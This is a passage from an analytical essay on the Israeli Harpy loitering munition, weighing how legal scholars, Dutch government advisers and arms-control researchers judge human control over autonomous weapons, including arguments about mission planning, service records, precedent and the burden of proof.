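States have not settled how much human control a weapon like the Harpy requires, so most published opinions come from lawyers, political scientists and government advisers. They largely agree that, after launch, the Harpy chooses which radar to attack and, according to IAI's description, nobody can stop it. They disagree about whether a person who planned the attack carefully is still in control when the Harpy makes that choice.

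### Who has taken a side?

Many authors cite the Harpy as an example of an AWS, but classifying a weapon this way does not mean accepting or condemning it. Scharre is the most quoted of these authors. In a two-part essay for the website Just Security in 2014, when he worked at CNAS, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons generally did not exist, with the rare exceptions of the Harpy and the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. Scharre (2018) still used the Harpy as an example of a fully autonomous weapon in briefing slides. He thinks such weapons raise serious legal, ethical and military problems, but neither text approves or condemns the Harpy.

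The general arguments made by Horowitz, Schmitt and Thurnher, and the legal scholar William Boothby do not show that they support the Harpy. Horowitz writes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that lethal autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today", but this is not an assessment of the Harpy. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* discusses the legality of autonomous weapons in general, in response to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report. Boothby's view of what counts as an attack, discussed earlier, does not settle whether a Harpy attack is acceptable.

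Sari comes closer to acceptance, as do the AIV and the CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law respectively. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) uses the Harpy to illustrate a category of weapon that the two bodies accept under certain conditions. Sharkey, by contrast, criticises the Harpy by name, as do Amoroso and Tamburrini. Bode and Watts worry about what it led to, and Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons in general in *Programmed to Obey* (2025).

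| Assessor | On the Harpy by name | On autonomous weapons generally |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Fully autonomous; no verdict | Serious problems, but control standards should not rule out most existing weapons |
| AIV and CAVV, 2015 | An example of a weapon with the human "out of the loop" | Acceptable under meaningful human control |
| Sari | A modest delegation of the duty to verify targets | Proportionality is harder to delegate |
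| Sharkey | Cannot tell what is underneath a radar | Wants a ban on autonomous targeting |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | "Problematic" autonomy | A person should choose or approve targets in most attacks |
| Bode and Watts | Different from munitions whose operators authorise strikes | Want binding rules |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | Do not discuss it | Object even if the weapons obey the law |

### Is planning an attack a form of control?

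The Dutch advisers' case for accepting the Harpy depends on a distinction between two loops. The narrow loop is the selection and attack of an individual target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set an objective, choose targets and weapons, consider the likely harm to civilians and plan the mission. With a Harpy, people no longer take part in the narrow loop, but they still run the wider one.

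AIV and CAVV argue that the weapon doesn't really decide anything, because it follows rules that people wrote and responds to signals from its sensor. The decision to use force is made when the commander deploys the weapon, rather than just before the strike. That commander therefore needs to know more than one who can still intervene, including how likely the sensor is to misread a signal, whether the software could allow false targets, and in what conditions the weapon becomes hard to predict. A commander who sends the weapon somewhere unsuitable can be held accountable.

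AIV and CAVV report that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots in 2013, thought this could be a useful interpretation of meaningful human control when a weapon operates in a clearly defined area for a limited time. Mission A fits that description well.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach "overly permissive", and a hypothetical weapon illustrates their concern. Suppose a drone attacks any heavy lorry it finds in a province over the course of a month, and a commander has chosen the province, the month and the class of target after a proper staff process. If planning counts as control, the commander controls this attack, and the same would be true if the drone attacked anyone carrying a rifle.

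AIV and CAVV can answer this because they do not consider every plan good enough. They write that control gets weaker as a weapon's tasks broaden, its surroundings change faster, its deployment lasts longer and it moves more freely. They also require commanders to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The lorry drone and the Harpy in mission C would both fail by these standards. Mission B does well because its task is narrow, but badly on duration and movement. These verdicts are inferred from the advisers' standards, since they never grade a Harpy mission themselves.

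This answer keeps the approach from approving every weapon, but it also means that planning alone proves very little. Control depends on how much the planner knows and how long that knowledge stays accurate. An assessor can use the wider loop to decide where to look for control, but not to measure it. The loop would be nearly useless as a pass mark, because the only weapon completely outside it would be one that set its own objective and chose when and where to deploy, and the advisers doubted that any state would want such a weapon.

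The advisers have since become stricter. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) urges the Dutch government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for semi-autonomous ones, but it is unclear which group the Harpy belongs to. In 2015 the advisers defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human involvement "in the narrow loop", which fits the Harpy. Their 2022 definition of fully autonomous weapons is almost the same but leaves out those four words. The ban would cover the Harpy if "human involvement" means choosing the individual target, but not if programming a search area and a signal library is enough.

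Another passage in the 2022 advice rejects weapons that work without any possibility of human intervention, which seems to rule out the Harpy. But the same sentence describes systems that learn their own rules, and nothing published suggests that the Harpy does.

While the Dutch cabinet waited for the new advice, it still used the older idea, repeating in a parliamentary paper its March 2016 position that people must always be in the wider loop. GroenLinks, a green party, had already objected to that position in questions. When the cabinet replied to the new advice, it pointed out that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is or what meaningful human control means. The paper, the questions and the reply are all on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's website for official publications.

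### Does a narrow class of targets make the Harpy acceptable?

The planning argument is more convincing when people can foresee what will trigger the weapon, and radars are a narrower and more clearly military class than lorries. Bode and Watts accept part of this point, as they want states to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a category that includes the Harpy's targets.

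The Harpy also looks restrained next to newer weapons. In a 2023 post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts report that 14 of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue have target profiles that include people. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas.

A user who knows that the Harpy attacks only a narrow class of targets still does not know who will be near the target, as the school roof example shows. Scharre raises a similar concern from a military point of view in his 2014 essay, arguing that before an armed force lets a machine hunt for targets, it has to trust that the software makes few errors and captures all the relevant information. The narrow class counts in the Harpy's favour in mission A, where the planner can supply what the signal library leaves out, but in mission C it settles only what kind of target the Harpy will attack, which is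 the easiest part of the question.

### Does long service show that people can use it lawfully?

One argument for accepting the Harpy is that if such weapons were impossible to control, the problem would have become apparent by now. The Harpy entered service in the early 1990s, and there is no documented case of an unlawful strike with it. Armed forces have used other autonomous functions for longer. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, quotes an American statement to the UN expert group that there is "substantial State practice" going back decades.

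There is no documented case of a lawful Harpy strike either. How informative an error-free record is depends on the number of strikes in it. If a fraction p of strikes go wrong, each independently of the others, the chance of n strikes without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5 per cent, an error rate of p is hard to reconcile with a clean record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a highest plausible error rate of roughly 3/n when n is large.

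Outsiders may also miss errors, especially those in enemy territory. If they hear about only one in five, the highest plausible error rate is five times what it would be if they heard about all of them.

| Strikes with no reported error | Highest plausible error rate if every error becomes public | Highest plausible error rate if one in five becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
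| 30 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

The Harpy's public record is in the top row. IAI or its customers may know of many successful strikes, but they have not published the details. Even 300 faultless strikes in empty desert would be weak evidence of how it would perform in mission C, where there are far more things to hit by mistake.

A weapon can also have a problem that goes unnoticed through years of service. Horowitz and Scharre write that supervised defensive systems have existed for decades without raising significant questions about whether they are legal or appropriate. But they mention in a footnote that one of these systems, the American Patriot, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. The Patriot had been in service for nearly twenty years by then. In his 2014 essay, Scharre blames the accidents partly on people's incomplete understanding of how the system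 worked.

The Harpy's long service is weak evidence about human control. It shows that several governments thought the weapon was worth buying, but a Harpy can be stored in its canister for thirty years without anyone learning how it behaves near an airport.

### Why have so few armed forces built one?

Scharre asked in his 2014 essay why weapons like the Harpy were so rare. Many countries had built systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, but he knew of no other loitering weapon in use like the Harpy, even though the technology was decades old. One might expect many more if armed forces had been confident that such weapons were both useful and controllable.

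Part of Scharre's answer comes from the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States fielded in the 1980s to search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The navy retired it in the 1990s. According to officers he cites, nobody had properly worked out how to use it. Ships had no good way of finding distant targets, so their officers did not know where to fire the missile. If they had known, they could have used an ordinary homing missile.

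This history doesn't clearly favour either side. The navy seems to have given up the missile because it was impractical, not because anyone thought it was wrong. But it was impractical because its users knew too little about where the targets were, which is also the main objection to mission B.

Scharre also thinks armed forces prefer weapons that stay in contact with a person, because contact reduces the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians, or of wasting an expensive munition. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering weapon from the 1990s, never entered service, and the version in development when he wrote had a human in the loop. Israel also added a human to the loop with the Harop.

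More ordinary problems may explain some of the other cases. Britain tested the Fire Shadow loitering munition between 2008 and 2011 and planned to send it to Afghanistan in 2012, but cancelled the deployment over doubts about its reliability. Watts puts the reported loss from the programme at £95 million.

Loitering munitions have become much more common since Scharre wrote. Bode and Watts report that fewer than ten states produced them in 2017 and nearly 24 did by mid-2022. But most manufacturers say an operator has to authorise each strike, so weapons that work like the Harpy still appear to be a small minority. If the manufacturers are right, Scharre's view of what armed forces prefer still holds.

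But the technical difference between the two kinds of weapon seems to have shrunk. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack militias autonomously in 2020. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully controls the weapon's missions. Yet STM had previously advertised both autonomous and manual modes, according to Bode and Watts. They also quote the head of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

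Scharre expected jamming to make militaries decide whether a munition that loses contact with its operator should attack only a target someone has already picked or look for one by itself. In 2014, a military that wanted the munition to search by itself might have needed a new weapon, but with some newer munitions it may only need to change a setting.

### Has the Harpy set a bad precedent?

Bode and Watts distinguish loitering munitions by what triggers a strike. For most of them it is a person's authorisation, but for the Harpy it is a sensor reading.

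This distinction needs some refinement, because a sensor reading also triggers the strike in the American sensor fuzed weapon. That weapon, which carries the BLU-108 submunitions that Sharkey criticised, scatters small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each warhead fires when its sensor detects a hot object. In his 2014 essay, Scharre nevertheless calls the weapon semi-autonomous, because the pilot has seen the group of vehicles and chosen to attack it. He adds that if a pilot released the weapon blindly over an area, it would be selecting its own targets.

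The objection to the Harpy is therefore strongest in missions B and C, where the sensor reading determines both what the weapon attacks and when the warhead goes off. It is much weaker in mission A because the user has already chosen the radar.

The argument about precedents applies even if mission A goes perfectly. Bode and Huelss, in a book on autonomous weapons and international norms, argue that these weapons shape what people regard as an appropriate use of force. If states buy and operate a weapon for decades and nobody openly examines how much control its users have, that amount of control can come to seem normal, and designers and diplomats may then treat it as a starting point. Bode and Watts complain that people in the international debate often present current practice as "best practice", when it may show what states ought to prohibit.

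Assessors who say the Harpy crosses a line have some evidence. Watts describes how operators of air-defence systems went from actively controlling them to passively supervising them, and sometimes lost track of how the systems made targeting decisions. Early loitering munitions like the Harpy mainly targeted radars, while later ones also attack vehicles and people, sometimes in cities.

But the Harpy has evidently not set the standard for human control. If it had, most later loitering munitions would presumably have left out the operator too, yet their manufacturers say they have one. Bode and Watts themselves describe real-time human assessment of each targeting decision as the "current standard" and ask states to strengthen it. They could reply that an operator who is tired, under fire and used to trusting the machine adds little real control. That may be true of the newer weapons, but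 it does not show that the Harpy caused the problem.

The precedent argument works better as a reason to write rules than as a judgment of one attack. If the danger comes from unexamined habits, states could reduce it by spelling out when they would accept the use of a Harpy. They might, for example, allow only short searches for radars in small areas without civilians.

It is unclear whether Bode and Watts would accept that rule, or the Harpy's use in mission A. Their call for real-time human assessment of every targeting decision would exclude the Harpy from all three missions. However, they also recommend keeping loitering munitions that function as AWS out of populated areas, which would be unnecessary if they wanted states to stop using them altogether.

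### What if the Harpy never made a mistake?

Shany and Shereshevsky raise an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors would not resolve. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, so a soldier can hold fire out of mercy or because another death would achieve nothing. An autonomous weapon uses force whenever its rules allow it. They regard the soldier's freedom to refrain as part of human dignity, and they find more support for it in human rights law than in the law of armed conflict. Their standard example, a drone that loiters over a battlefield and identifies its own targets, is similar to the Harpy.

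Suppose a radar switches on ten minutes before a ceasefire and is still a lawful target because it could guide a missile in that time. A Harop operator who saw six young conscripts around it might decide to spare them, but a Harpy would dive at the radar without anyone making that choice.

Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of meaningful human control, and the ceasefire example shows the difference. In the first, control is a way to ensure that people follow existing law. In the second, it is a separate requirement, so an attack can be wrong even if it is lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky take the second view, so they can assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons are more precise than people and still object to them.

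*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges arguments of this general kind, including the claim that machines are unacceptable because they cannot feel compassion. People also bring worse feelings to war. AIV and CAVV summarise the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger or desire for revenge. The Harpy has no emotions, so it will never attack an ambulance out of spite, though it will never spare a radar crew out of pity either.

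A better reply for the Harpy is that its user can also decide not to attack at any time before launch. Someone who fires HARM gives up that freedom for four and a half minutes, and few people object. A Harpy user gives it up for longer but can limit that time by choosing a short search. The objection therefore has some force in mission A and much more in mission B. It would be stronger still against a weapon that hunts people, because its intended targets would be the soldiers whom someone might want to spare.

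### Three choices behind the disagreement

Assessors can agree on everything published about the Harpy and still reach opposite verdicts because they choose to judge different things, in different ways.

Assessors have to choose whether control applies to the mission or to each strike. AIV and CAVV prefer to examine the whole targeting process, while Article 36 asks about individual attacks. The choice hardly matters in mission A, which has one weapon and one known target. But if a commander sends twelve Harpys on mission B, the commander controls the mission in the sense of having decided to suppress the air defences in that area, yet may know nothing about the places the weapons will hit. Looking at the mission as a whole is reasonable only if the planner has considered every place where a strike could plausibly happen.

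Assessors also have to choose whether to grade the weapon or its use. Scharre notes in his 2014 essay that the Harpy's seeker may work much like an ordinary anti-radar missile's, and that the main difference is the weapon's intended use. Someone who grades uses can accept mission A and reject mission C, while someone who grades weapons will ask what the Harpy makes possible, including in the hands of a careless commander.

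The right assessment depends on who needs it. A commander controls how the weapon is used and should be judged on that. A government considering an export has much less control. After Israel delivered Harpys to China, it could not set their search areas or check their radar libraries. An exporter therefore has good reason to grade the weapon by the worst use it can realistically expect from the buyer.

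Finally, assessors have to choose who bears the burden of proof when the facts are secret. Watts writes that outsiders generally can't tell whether a weapon counts as an AWS, because they can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. IAI has reportedly claimed that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, which contradicts its own brochure for the Harpy. Assessors who expect critics to prove their case can clear the Harpy because no failures have been documented, while those who expect proof from its maker and users will hold the same lack of evidence against them.

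The burden of proof should fall mainly on the maker and the users, since only they can run the tests or see the results. They can legitimately keep some details secret, such as the contents of the signal library, because an enemy that knew them could change its radars to avoid a match. But this doesn't justify hiding whether the Harpy has an abort link or a timer, whether it ignores radars outside its boundary, or how often it mistakes a ship's radar for a target in tests.

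Watts points to a precedent for this kind of openness. The United States briefed the UN expert group on its Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, which defends bases against incoming fire, explaining which functions were automated and what its operators did. A similar briefing on the Harpy could show whether several of mission A's conditions are met, but it would not change anyone's mind about mercy or dignity.
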